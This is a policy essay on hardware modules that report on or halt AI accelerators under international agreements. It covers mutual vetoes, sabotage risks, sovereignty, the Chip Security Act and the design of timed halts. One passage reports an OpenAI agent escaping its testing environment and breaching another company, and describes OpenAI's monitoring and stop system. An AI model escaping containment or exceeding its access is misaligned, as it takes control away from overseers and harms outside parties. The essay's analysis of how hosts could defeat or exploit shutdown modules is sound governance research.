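Some writers think the power to stop a rival's machines could make conflict less likely. Aarne and Petrie consider a mutual veto, in which each bloc could disable much of the other's AI compute by withholding licences. They don't expect states to use it regularly. It would be meant to give a state that was falling behind some leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology.

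They describe this as a milder version of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025. Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain dominance by building superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with covert action and cyberattacks, and escalate to physical attacks on data centres.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that states will have strong reasons to threaten this kind of sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it. Hendrycks and Khoja think that clear escalation steps and verification would make the threats less likely to end in war. A licence veto would be gentler than sabotage because it damages nothing and the state that used it could reverse it.

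Critics doubt that sabotage would stop a determined rival. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that developers can restore the last good copy of their model, and that Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. In tabletop exercises that MIRI cites, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both countries without stopping either. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if projects became very resistant to sabotage, deterrence would depend on threats of ballistic attack and become dangerously unstable.

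A licence veto would avoid much of this problem as long as the modules stayed secure. It could stop every accelerator that needed the licence, and a rival couldn't escape it just by improving its defences against hackers.

It would help less in deciding when to act. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists unclear red lines and limited visibility among MAIM's weaknesses. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without precise limits. They note nobody has taken down the US power grid with a cyberattack, although the United States has never specified exactly what would provoke a nuclear response.

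Governance modules could make a rival's activities more visible, but nothing would limit the veto to dangerous AI work. An approver could withhold its signature over a trade dispute as easily as over a forbidden training run. Refusing to sign is much cheaper and safer than attacking a data centre, which makes the threat more believable, but states may also be quicker to carry it out.

The veto also restrains both states only while both are vulnerable to it. A state with a secret bypass could use its own veto without fearing its rival's, and the rival might not find out about the bypass until its own machines stopped. A state with few accelerators would also have an advantage, because it would lose little if everyone's machines halted.

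Aarne and Petrie suggest separating the accelerators used for AI research from those that run existing models, particularly in critical systems, and applying the veto only to research. If a state abused the veto, its rival's research would stop, but the rival's hospitals could keep using their AI tools. A narrower veto could cover only training runs that push the frontier of AI, which would limit the harm from abuse, but Aarne and Petrie expect it to be harder to build.

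### Sabotage when the module can only report

Aarne and Petrie note that verification alone gives governments no new power to restrict computing directly, because the host can always refuse to provide evidence. A saboteur could still damage the host's reputation by triggering an alarm, interrupting the heartbeats or forging a report.

Forging a report is probably the hardest of these, since the saboteur needs a private key that should never leave the enclosure, but a dishonest manufacturer might have kept a copy. The host could protect itself by recording every message its modules send, so that a forged report would have no matching entry. The mismatch would justify looking for a stolen key, although the verifier might suspect the host of deleting the entry.

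Provoking a genuine alarm is easier, and the result is harder to disprove. If the verifier already received 100 accidental alarms a year, a saboteur who provoked another 20 could force 20 more inspections, and the increase might look like bad luck. The verifier also has a motive to do this, because each extra inspection would let it see inside a rival's data centres.

The host may also have a motive to set off its own alarms, because inspectors who expect an innocent cause may overlook real tampering. A yearly limit on inspections would prevent the verifier from abusing alarms to gain access, but it would also make this tactic more effective, because inspectors could use up their visits on staged alarms.

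Report-only modules protect the host's work only if they are physically unable to interrupt it. A module on the accelerator's main data path could block data even if its approved software only sends reports, so a saboteur who compromised it might still halt the work. A device that only reads a copy of the data would avoid this risk but be easier to deceive.

A forged report does the most harm if the other side believes it and abandons the agreement. But governments would have to decide to do that, and they could examine the evidence first. If the machines shut down automatically, the host can contest the shutdown only after the damage has begun.

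## Would states accept hardware that can switch off their computers?

Some governments would refuse the module even if engineers solved the problems of false halts and sabotage, and it stopped accelerators only when the host had broken the rules. These governments regard the decision to stop those machines as theirs.

### What the host would give up

After a report, the host can admit inspectors or refuse them, explain what happened, or leave the agreement. Each choice may have drawbacks, but the host's accelerators keep running while it decides. An automatic halt stops the accelerators before the host can argue its case, perhaps to approvers who benefit from keeping them off.

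The sovereignty objection is therefore narrower than a complaint about foreign interference, which applies to inspections too. A host that accepts automatic shutdown hands part of a future decision to a device and its approvers before anyone knows the circumstances. How much it hands over depends on the design. If only a broken seal can trigger the shutdown, the host gives up little as long as it leaves the enclosures alone. If the hardware needs an operating licence, the approvers decide again each time the licence expires. If the hardware is permanently disabled, even the approvers can't reverse the shutdown.

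International law has long rejected the claim that such promises violate sovereignty. In 1921 Germany refused to let the steamship *Wimbledon*, which was carrying munitions for Poland, through the Kiel Canal. The Treaty of Versailles had opened the canal to ships of all nations at peace with Germany, but Germany argued that it had to stay neutral in the war between Poland and Soviet Russia. The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled against Germany in 1923, holding that the right to make binding agreements is itself part of sovereignty. By the same reasoning, a state that accepts a module by treaty is exercising its sovereignty.

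However, Germany had been able to turn the ship away, and two years later the court could only order it to pay damages. Treaties usually leave states able to break a promise and accept the consequences, and governments value this option most in emergencies they didn't foresee when they signed. A shutdown built into the hardware would remove the option, or at least delay it until the host found a way around the module.

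### Why a state might agree anyway

That option worries the other side. If the host can drop its commitment whenever it becomes inconvenient, its rival has to prepare for that and may keep a forbidden project ready. A state that wants its rival firmly bound can hardly insist on being free to withdraw itself.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on three quantities. A state gains from a mutual shutdown agreement, compared with having no agreement, if

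*value of the rival's restraint > cost of its own restraint + expected loss from wrongful halts*

Suppose a state values its rival's restraint at 10 units, loses 4 by restraining itself, and expects to lose another 2 from false halts, sabotage and abuse by approvers. If both states accept the module, it gains 4 units overall. If the rival imposed the module without accepting one itself, the state would get nothing in return and lose 6. A government could therefore reasonably welcome a module in a joint agreement but reject identical hardware that a foreign supplier demanded.

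A state would also compare shutdown with reporting, which avoids most wrongful halts. If report-only modules secured 9 of the 10 units of restraint, the state would gain 5 from reporting (9 − 4) and only 4 from shutdown. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why shutdown has to add enough restraint to outweigh the risks it adds.

Those risks may also grow while the agreement is in force. A government that thought war was likely might put its expected loss from wrongful halts at 7 instead of 2. It would then be better off outside the agreement, even though its rival most needs reassurance during a crisis.

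Mutual limits are harder to defend to a third country that hosts data centres but has no vote on the rules. If two great powers wrote the ruleset and signed the licences, that country would see the limit as imposed on it. It might still accept the module as a condition of buying accelerators, but it would have good reason to look for another supplier.

### Which computers could a state put at risk?

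The damage from a wrongful halt depends on what the accelerators are doing. If it stops a commercial training run, a company loses time and money, which insurance or an agreed compensation fund could cover. If it stops a system that a hospital or power grid relies on, people who had nothing to do with the dispute may get hurt. Even a halt that followed the rules could be unacceptable in that case.

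Military computing is the hardest case. A commander can't rely on a system that an enemy might switch off in the first hours of a war, and no government is likely to accept that risk in exchange for limits on AI research. Reporting is also a problem because regular messages from a military data centre could reveal where it is and when it is busy.

The easy solution would be to exempt military and essential services from automatic shutdown. But all three kinds of work can run on the same accelerators, so a government could hide a forbidden training run behind an exemption. How much this matters depends on the number of exempt machines. Training a model on 100,000 accelerators for 90 days takes 9 million accelerator-days. At the same efficiency, the job would take:

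- about 25 years on 1,000 exempt accelerators;
- about two and a half years on 10,000;
- six months on 50,000.

A small exemption would therefore be fairly safe, as long as the host couldn't connect many exempt clusters into a large one. More efficient training methods would shorten all these times, so the limit would need regular revision. The verifier would also need to count the exempt machines and check that they stayed separate. A military host might resist this almost as strongly as a shutdown.

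### China's suspicion of the H20

A 2025 dispute over Nvidia's H20 showed how a government reacts when it merely suspects that a foreign chip contains an off-switch. Nvidia had designed the H20, a less powerful accelerator, for China to satisfy US export controls. The US government blocked its sale in April and relented in July. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors", hidden ways for an outsider to access or control the chip.

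The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, and claims by American AI experts that Nvidia already had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely. It published no technical evidence that the H20 contained any such technology.

Nvidia denied having any backdoors. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, argued more broadly that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent weakness that hackers could exploit. He compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports chip tracking, quotes Nvidia's slogan in *The Chip Security Act*: "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." It also quotes Nvidia's view that software features under the user's control are not hardware backdoors.

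China may have had commercial motives, since it wants its companies to buy Chinese accelerators. But even sincere suspicion would be hard to dispel, because Nvidia can't easily prove that billions of transistors contain no hidden function, and a Chinese buyer has to consider what the US government might order Nvidia to do. American proposals only to track chips also raised fears of remote shutdown, which suggests that a report-only device from a rival would face some of the same resistance.

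### What the Chip Security Act would require

The best-known of the American tracking proposals is the Chip Security Act, which is meant to stop smugglers from taking advanced chips to countries such as China. Its authors have changed it considerably since Senator Tom Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025). Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, by a vote that The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* lists as 42 to 0. In June, Representative Bill Huizenga offered another version for the annual defence bill, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The three differ on the points that matter most here:

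| Version | Location | Reports of tampering | Disabling chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025, Senate | Exported chips must have location verification within 180 days | Exporters must report credible information about tampering | The Commerce Department must study ways to modify the functions of illicitly acquired chips |
| March 2026, House committee | Within a year, exported chips must have a mechanism for checking whether someone has diverted them | Commerce's rule must require reports | A clause protects the chips' functionality |
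| June 2026, House amendment | Much the same, also within a year | Commerce's rule may require reports | The Act does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch |

The original bill left room for a kill switch, since Commerce would have had to require any additional mechanism it found appropriate. By March 2026, however, the committee's version included the clause protecting functionality, according to FDD Action (2026), which urged members of Congress to vote for that version.

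Under the June text of the Act, nothing in the section directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area.) This wording does not prohibit kill switches, so the CAIS Action Fund goes further than the text when it describes the Act as explicitly forbidding them. A neighbouring clause also preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers, so a foreign buyer could still worry that a later administration would find the authority to require a kill switch elsewhere.

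The June text also doesn't require a tracking device in every chip. Commerce could accept periodic inspections, signed statements from US-headquartered companies that control the chips, or "ping-based" location checks. In a ping-based check, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after 0.8 milliseconds can have come from at most 80 kilometres (50 miles) away:

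*maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2*

A host can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster, so a chip may seem further away than it is but not nearer. Network congestion also delays replies, so it can make a chip that is where it should be look smuggled. The June text allows for this by giving companies reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism before they have to report a failure. An automatic halt would need a similar grace period.

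Some of the criticism concerns stricter wording than the June text. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that requiring location verification in every exported chip could make the chips less secure. Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* objects to possible workload checks, which the May 2025 bill directed Commerce to study but the June text doesn't mention. It also predicts that Chinese companies will advertise their products as tracking-free, including to US allies. The CAIS Action Fund replies that companies would hold the location data and notify the government only of credible evidence of diversion or tampering, and that the location checks couldn't reveal or interrupt a chip's work.

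Rehman, by contrast, finds the committee's version too lax because it doesn't require random inspections, so those being inspected could move incriminating items off-site before the auditors arrived. Improved mechanisms also might not become mandatory until about four years after the Act passed.

The Act was not yet law in early December 2026. In July, a news item reprinted in *Tech* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026) reported that senators planned to include it in their version of the defence bill, along with two other measures on China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's objection that week. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for adding a group of chip bills to the final package, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense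 Bill* (Political Wire, 2026).

The June text of the Act excludes chips inside the United States, so American data centres would not have to prove anything and the limit would not be mutual. China's reaction to the Act is therefore poor evidence of how it would respond to a module that both countries built and had to use.

### Nvidia starts checking locations itself

Nvidia has moved towards reporting before the law requires it. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud providers that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Commerce Department. It covers more than 100,000 GPUs, or about 0.5% of the 20.2 million accelerators that Koopmanschap and Barten cite.

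The timing of Nvidia's tighter checks suggests political pressure. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) notes that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was about to answer questions in Congress about export controls. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had announced a rule on remote access, arguing that without it, data centres in third countries could help customers bypass its restrictions. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes a report that cloud providers there must join a monitoring programme to become official partners.

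The requirement is compatible with what Nvidia said in 2025, because the tool reports but does not disable anything. But Nvidia also defended software features by saying that users control them, and that defence is weaker when the supplier makes the feature compulsory.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) found no start date for the requirement. It also cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to show that a chip has moved from Europe to China, but it may not distinguish Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across the strait. An inspector could visit to check where a chip is, whereas hardware designed to switch chips off when they cross a border would sometimes switch off chips that had never crossed it.

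Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, wants to go beyond reporting. He plans a bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and the licence would be checked before the chip could connect. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays this from an interview in MIT Technology Review. If Foster's rule covered exported chips, the US government would gain much the same power that China accused it in 2025 of already having.

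### A government's off-switch for its own companies

Governments are less hesitant about shutdown when they would control it. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) describes a US bill from July 2026 that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to throttle a powerful AI model or shut it down. The bill covers models that cost at least $100 million to train, sets fines of up to $20 million a day, and exempts incidents during red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into misbehaving.

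Such a law raises serious questions about government power but not about sovereignty, because states already order companies in their territory to close unsafe factories and ground aircraft. An AI company can challenge such an order in court and lobby to change the law, and voters can remove the government that issued it. A state has no comparable remedy when a rival stops its accelerators, unless the treaty creates one.

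The bill also leaves the final decision to people, since officials have to give the order and the company has to carry it out. A company that ignored an order throughout a 90-day training run would owe at most $1.8 billion in fines. If it expected to earn more than that, it might disobey, which an automatic hardware halt would prevent.

Domestic powers like these could still help an international agreement. If a verifier received an alarm, it could ask the host government to stop the data centre under its own laws, and the host would remain in charge. This arrangement would work well if a company was cheating without its government's knowledge, but it would be useless if the government itself was responsible for the violation.

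### Locks on nuclear weapons

States have accepted built-in blocks on far more sensitive machines than accelerators. A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered PALs for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO forces in Europe, where an officer might have used one without orders or allied troops might have seized one. Some later PALs also lock the weapon after too many wrong attempts.

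The president's authority is needed to release the codes, so the lock protects the US government from its own subordinates, its allies and thieves. It does not restrict a president who wants to use the weapon. A governance module, by contrast, is meant to restrain the host government itself, and a rival would help decide when it does so.

The United States wanted the Soviet Union to have similar locks, since an unauthorised Soviet launch would have been as dangerous as an American one. In December 1962 the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described PALs in a public speech, partly so that Moscow would learn about them. After the Cold War, Washington also paid for secure containers and better railway wagons to protect Russian warheads. Neither effort gave the United States a code that could block a Russian weapon, and each country kept full control of its own arsenal.

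PALs are therefore good evidence that rivals can share safety methods, but little evidence that states would accept a lock that a rival partly controls. Some governments have not even wanted a lock that they alone control. British Trident submarines can fire without a code from London so that they can retaliate if an attack has destroyed the government.

The Thor missile is a closer precedent for shared control. Between 1959 and 1963, Britain's Royal Air Force operated 60 of these American-built missiles from British soil. Each launch required two keys, one held by a British officer and the other by an American, so either government could prevent it. Britain accepted the American veto because it got missiles sooner than it could have built its own.

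But Britain and the United States were close allies, and Britain had bombers carrying its own nuclear weapons. If the Americans had withheld their key, Britain would still have had a deterrent. A state that put modules on all its accelerators would have no such reserve. It might be more willing to accept a rival's veto over only some of them, which fits the idea of exempting military machines.

A missile also sits unused almost all the time, so a lock that wrongly stayed shut for an afternoon in peacetime would probably do no harm, and the owner might not notice. Accelerators run around the clock, so halting them wrongly causes damage immediately.

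### Would an open design settle it?

Building the modules jointly could address much of the suspicion that surrounded the H20, where the buyer had to trust a foreign seller about a product it hadn't designed. If engineers from both states developed the module together and published its design, each side could look for hidden functions before any accelerator depended on it. Both sides would still have to check samples of the finished devices against the design.

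Publishing everything could help attackers, though. Good cryptography stays secure even when an opponent knows everything except the key, but tamper sensors benefit more from secrecy. IBM, for example, made the conductors in its 4758 hard to find. The host would need to see the layout to be confident that the module was harmless, but the same drawings might show it where to drill. Joint designers would have to assume that the host knows the full design and build sensors that work anyway.

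If the rules are published and the host can test a planned workload against the exact ruleset, the host is less likely to cause a halt by accident, and approvers will find it harder to invent a violation after the fact. Publication helps most with simple rules, such as a limit on the number of operations. A rule that relied on a classifier to decide whether a workload was AI training could still surprise an honest host. Publication also doesn't stop the approvers from changing the rules later.

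A written ban on secret commands would give little assurance, because a state that planned to shut down its rival's machines would be willing to break it. Building the module without remote commands would be more convincing. If the agreement needed them, the module could reject any command that the host had not been able to record. The host still couldn't prevent a shutdown, but it could show other governments who had ordered it.

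These measures reduce the expected loss from wrongful halts, so they could persuade a government that objects mainly because it fears spying, sabotage or arbitrary treatment. They do not address the objection to giving anyone else authority over a government's computers, because even a perfectly transparent module is designed to stop the machines when the host wants them to run.

Time limits come closer to meeting that objection. Under a binding commitment, a host could stop renewing and be free after a fixed number of months, much as members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can leave after giving three months' notice. A shorter period would be easier for the host to accept but would give its rival less time to prepare.

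## Can one module both report and halt?

One module can both report and halt, using the same enclosure, sensors and signing key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes tamper-proof chips as, in effect, tamper-evident chips with enforcement built in, and estimates that they would take one to five years to develop. A designer could build a module that reports every alarm but halts the accelerators only after a delay, only in one enclosure, or only for some kinds of work. These compromises reduce the harm from a false halt, but each also gives a cheating host something to exploit.

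### Report first, halt if nobody clears the alarm

In a timed halt, the module sends the verifier a signed alarm and starts a countdown. If an authorised party decides the alarm was false, it signs a clearance for that device and that alarm, and the countdown stops. If no clearance arrives in time, the module halts the accelerator.

The delay gives people a chance to deal with false alarms, which would probably far outnumber real ones. The countdown would also run out without anyone ordering a halt, which matters because governments can be slow to decide. European governments waited six years to use snapback against Iran.

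However, a cheating host can use the delay too. Suppose the countdown lasts 72 hours and a forbidden training run needs 10,000 accelerators for 90 days, or 900,000 accelerator-days. If the host broke every seal, it would get three days of work from each accelerator, so it would need 300,000 accelerators to finish the run. The delay is therefore tolerable for large training runs, but it is far too long to protect a finished model, which the host could copy in minutes. To protect the model, the module would have to block outgoing transfers as soon as the alarm sounded.

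The countdown also has to keep running after the attack that triggered it. Someone who has cut through the enclosure would have 72 hours to find the clock and disconnect it. A timed halt is safer when the enclosure is intact and the alarm comes from a suspicious workload or a lost connection.

The agreement also has to settle who can clear an alarm. A host that could clear its own alarms would never face a halt, but if only the verifier could clear them, it could stop an innocent rival's machines by leaving a false alarm uncleared.

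### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI has a similar rule for its own AI models, but people carry it out. The Next Web (2026) reports that the rule followed a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and breached another company.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass possible problems to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system first picking up concerning activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The activity could therefore continue for about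 an hour after it is first picked up. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. Without it, staff may see an alert and carry on. US Rep. Casar's office pointed out in a letter that OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and that the evaluations continued both times.

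OpenAI has since made stopping faster and more automatic. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if the central system goes down, which makes the design fail-safe in the engineering sense. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), by November OpenAI was automatically stopping work if its monitoring detected that a model in training had reached the internet.

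None of these responds to hardware tampering. The 30-minute rule relies on human judgement, and even the automatic stop reacts to what a model does, not to a broken seal. OpenAI also owns the machines and sets the rules, so it can end a pause without convincing a rival. Its staff can investigate quickly because they have full access to the work. Foreign inspectors might need days to arrive, so an international countdown would have to last longer, unless inspectors could clear most alarms remotely using signed logs, temperature records and camera footage.

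### Stop one enclosure and save its work

A module can limit the damage from a false alarm by halting only the accelerators in its own enclosure. If each enclosure holds a server tray with four accelerators, a false halt at a site with 10,000 accelerators would stop 0.04% of them. The operator could swap in spares and resume the training run within minutes.

But this also means that a host loses little when an attack fails. It could practise on one tray at a time, and even if each attempt permanently disabled four accelerators, 100 failures would disable only 4% of the site's accelerators. If it then found a flaw shared by all the modules, it could use the same method on every remaining tray. The agreement could widen the halt when several enclosures raise alarms within a short time, but a saboteur could then stop the whole site by disturbing only a few enclosures.

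A reversible halt can also interrupt days of work. Before halting, the module could give the software a few minutes to save a checkpoint (a copy of the model and the state of its training).

But a cheating host could load that checkpoint onto accelerators without modules and continue the forbidden run there. Waiting for the save is also risky if the intruder is a thief. When the aim is to protect confidential data, Petrie and Aarne want the module to delete all data and keys as soon as it detects tampering.

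A better approach may be to save checkpoints throughout normal operation and encrypt them so that only intact modules can read them. A module that detected tampering could then delete everything immediately, and an honest host would lose only the work since the last checkpoint. But the host would depend on the modules for access to its own model, and could lose the model if too many modules failed.

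Saved work could also help an honest host clear its name. Petrie and Aarne describe an audit in which the hardware stores digital fingerprints of the accelerator's memory, taken at random times. The developer later gives auditors full copies of the memory from those times, and the code and data that explain how each copy led to the next. This could show what an accelerator was doing before an alarm, but it would also reveal sensitive details of the developer's methods to the auditors.

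### Let the other modules shut it out

A module whose seal has broken might not need to stop its accelerator if the other modules stop exchanging data with it. Petrie and Aarne's design for forming an encrypted cluster makes this possible:

1. The operator declares which devices will send data to each other.
2. Each guarantee processor obtains the public keys of the devices it will send data to, either from an outside governance system that approves the connections or from a table stored locally.
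3. It generates a random session key, encrypts a copy for each approved recipient, and sends the copies out.
4. Each recipient uses its private key to recover the session key, which it needs to read the data.

A module that has erased its private key can't complete the last step, so its accelerator can't join a new cluster. The owner can still use the accelerator for small jobs, but not for a training run that spans the site. If the alarm was false, engineers can install a new key.

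However, the exclusion may not take effect immediately, because a device that has already joined a cluster holds working session keys. Each sender uses the same session key for all its recipients, so an attacker who extracted the keys from one device could read the other senders' data or forge messages from them. The remaining modules would need to replace their session keys as soon as the alarm went off. If they relied on local tables, they might not be able to identify which device to exclude. An outside governance system could identify it for them, but whoever ran that system could also cut off devices that had not been tampered with.

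This method also works only while most modules are intact. If a host removed the modules from 2,000 accelerators and could still run the accelerators, it could connect them to each other with ordinary cables. The intact modules would reject data from these accelerators, but the 2,000 could still exchange data with each other.

### Fall back to a reduced service

A module can also keep an accelerator running but limit what it does. Throttling would limit the accelerator's speed, while flexHEG's baseline ruleset would limit the size and kind of job it could run once a licence or ruleset had expired. Petrie and colleagues compare the baseline to a bill of rights, because no authority could take away the permissions it grants.

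The baseline could allow any work on a small cluster. The modules would have to verify how many accelerators the cluster contained and that its connection to the outside was too slow for it to form part of a larger one. One possible threshold for "small" comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which leaves clusters equivalent to up to 16 Nvidia H100s unmonitored. A cluster equivalent to 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the limit above which the draft bans training runs.

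The bandwidth check is essential because a site with 10,000 H100s could divide them into 625 clusters of 16, which the host could then secretly link. If linking them lost no efficiency, the clusters could together reach the two-year total in little more than a day.

The baseline could also allow approved workloads on clusters of any size. Authorities would sign a particular AI model with particular safeguards, or a common scientific simulation, and the module would always let it run. Petrie and colleagues suggest that most chips used to run finished models could work this way all the time, so only developers would need operating licences. A hospital's approved AI tools could then keep working during a dispute over licences.

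Aarne and Petrie think a baseline would make it less dangerous for a ruleset to expire, and might remove the need for a separate way to extend one. States might also be more willing to accept majority voting on new rules if they could fall back on the baseline when they lost a vote. But Aarne and Petrie expect major states to reject any arrangement that could shut them out of frontier AI research indefinitely.

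They also consider a baseline very challenging to build into early versions of flexHEG, mainly because nobody could reliably repair it. An ordinary ruleset expires, which forces the host to install a corrected version. The baseline stays in force after everything else has expired, so a host that liked a loophole in it could refuse the correction. The host could even let its licence lapse on purpose to reach the loophole. A baseline would therefore have to be right from the start, and early software is likely to contain bugs.

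Its limits are also hard to choose, because the baseline must allow enough to protect the host but not so much that the rules no longer restrain anyone. Approving a model permanently is risky because people may discover how to misuse it only after its release. It also matters who grants approvals, since a state that could approve its own workloads could avoid the international rules.

A baseline is also poorly suited to a broken enclosure, because it relies on a working module to count the accelerators and check the workloads, and an intruder may have disabled that module. A baseline is more useful when the hardware is intact but a licence has expired, a connection has failed or the approvers can't agree.

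### Power off what nobody can verify

Article VII of the draft treaty also requires a technical body to decide whether the available methods give sufficient assurance that AI hardware is not doing prohibited work. If they don't, the hardware must be powered off, and inspectors or other approved mechanisms must continually verify that it stays off.

Officials judge whether verification methods are good enough, and people have to switch off the machines, so this is not an automatic tamper response either. If the methods aren't good enough yet, the rule can apply even to a data centre where every seal is intact and nobody has broken a rule. According to the draft's commentary, the chips are expected to need either continuous on-site monitoring or shutdown until remote monitoring matures, which suggests that the rule could apply widely at first.

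Article VII separately lists remote deactivation among the methods that verifiers may use. It would let the treaty's Executive Council disable chips if nobody could verify compliance. But the council would initially consist of the United States and China and could make such decisions only by consensus, so either country could veto the deactivation of its own chips.

The same article also allows milder restrictions. The technical body could limit the speed of the chips, their numerical precision or the bandwidth between them. With the training methods of 2025, chips linked by slow cables could run existing models but not train large new ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect governments to be more willing to join an agreement if its verification methods let permitted work continue. A training method that needed less communication between chips would undermine a bandwidth limit, so the technical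 body would have to keep revising the limit.

### Four incidents at one site

Suppose a site has 10,000 accelerators in 2,500 enclosures, each holding a tray of four. Over several years it experiences four incidents:

- A sensor fails in one enclosure.
- Someone opens one tray without authorisation.
- The seals on 500 enclosures, which hold 2,000 accelerators, break within an hour.
- The host announces that it is leaving the agreement and starts removing every module.

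The table compares three responses. The timed halt gives someone 72 hours to clear the alarm and affects only the enclosures that raised it. The table leaves out the short pause while a training job adjusts to losing a few machines.

| Incident | What the verifier learns at first | Report-only | Immediate permanent disablement | Timed reversible halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed sensor | One enclosure raised an alarm for an unknown reason | All 10,000 keep running, with nothing to undo | 9,996 keep running; the host loses four for good | All run for 72 hours; if nobody clears the alarm, four stop until someone does |
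| One opened tray | Someone opened an enclosure, but not who or why | All keep running, including any that an intruder has altered | 9,996 keep running; the host loses four for good | As above, but an intruder has 72 hours to defeat the halt |
| 500 broken seals | Something serious happened, perhaps an attack or a shared fault | All keep running | 8,000 keep running; the host loses 2,000 for good | All run for 72 hours, then 2,000 stop until someone clears them |
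| Host removes all modules | The host is leaving the agreement | All can keep running, with no module to monitor them | The host could lose all 10,000, if the response works | All run for up to 72 hours; the halt may never happen |

All three responses start with the same alarm, but they may differ in what they let the verifier learn later. Burning out the electronics could also destroy evidence of what triggered the alarm, so the log would need protection from the module's own response. A timed halt gives an honest host a reason to provide evidence quickly, because its machines will stop if it doesn't.

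Permanent disablement is a heavy penalty for a failed sensor, and a much heavier one if a cooling fault broke the 500 seals, because the host would lose a fifth of its site to an accident. If the host was cheating, the timed halt would give it up to 6,000 accelerator-days from the 2,000 machines, less than 1% of the 900,000 it would need for the forbidden training run. Cutting the countdown to one hour whenever hundreds of enclosures raised alarms together would limit the host to about 83 accelerator-days, but a cooling fault would then stop the machines before anyone had time to investigate.

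When only one tray has been opened, the verifier has less to fear from three more days of computing than from what the intruder does in that time. If the tray holds a valuable model, the module should delete its keys immediately, even if it lets the accelerators keep working. If the intruder is trying to learn how to bypass the module, even a short delay before shutdown could help them.

The timed halt is weakest when the host openly removes the modules. The host has no interest in clearing the alarms, and it can use the 72 hours to disconnect the devices meant to stop its accelerators. The halt would still work if the accelerators couldn't run without their modules, but then the countdown would make little difference. Permanent disablement could destroy each accelerator as the host opened its enclosure, but the host would probably stop after losing the first few and look for another way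 in. Report-only modules would alert the verifier almost immediately that the host was leaving the agreement, but the host would keep a complete, working data centre.

### Returning a halted machine to service

Before a halted accelerator restarts, someone has to confirm that its module still works. If the module kept its private key, a signed log may be enough, as with a missed heartbeat, and an official could then clear it remotely. Otherwise, after an inspection, engineers may have to fit a new enclosure and install a new key while both sides watch.

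The approver can then sign a licence for that device. The licence should require the current ruleset, so that the host can't use a halt to return to outdated rules. The other modules would then accept the device's new key, and the operator could reload the saved work.

A host might also claim that a halted accelerator was beyond repair and secretly keep it. Aarne and Petrie suggest sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction. They also suggest that devices record when they are switched on and off, so that inspectors can ask about unexplained gaps. The same precautions would help when an accelerator is permanently disabled, because it might still contain usable parts.

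Who must agree to the restart matters as much as who can trigger the halt. If the host could restart its machines alone, a halt would amount to a report with a brief interruption. If the verifier had to agree, it could keep a rival's accelerators idle long after finding a harmless fault. The agreement could require fewer signatures when the evidence suggests no tampering. For example, any one of several approvers might restart a machine with an intact enclosure and a complete log, while an opened machine would need signatures from both the host and the verifier.

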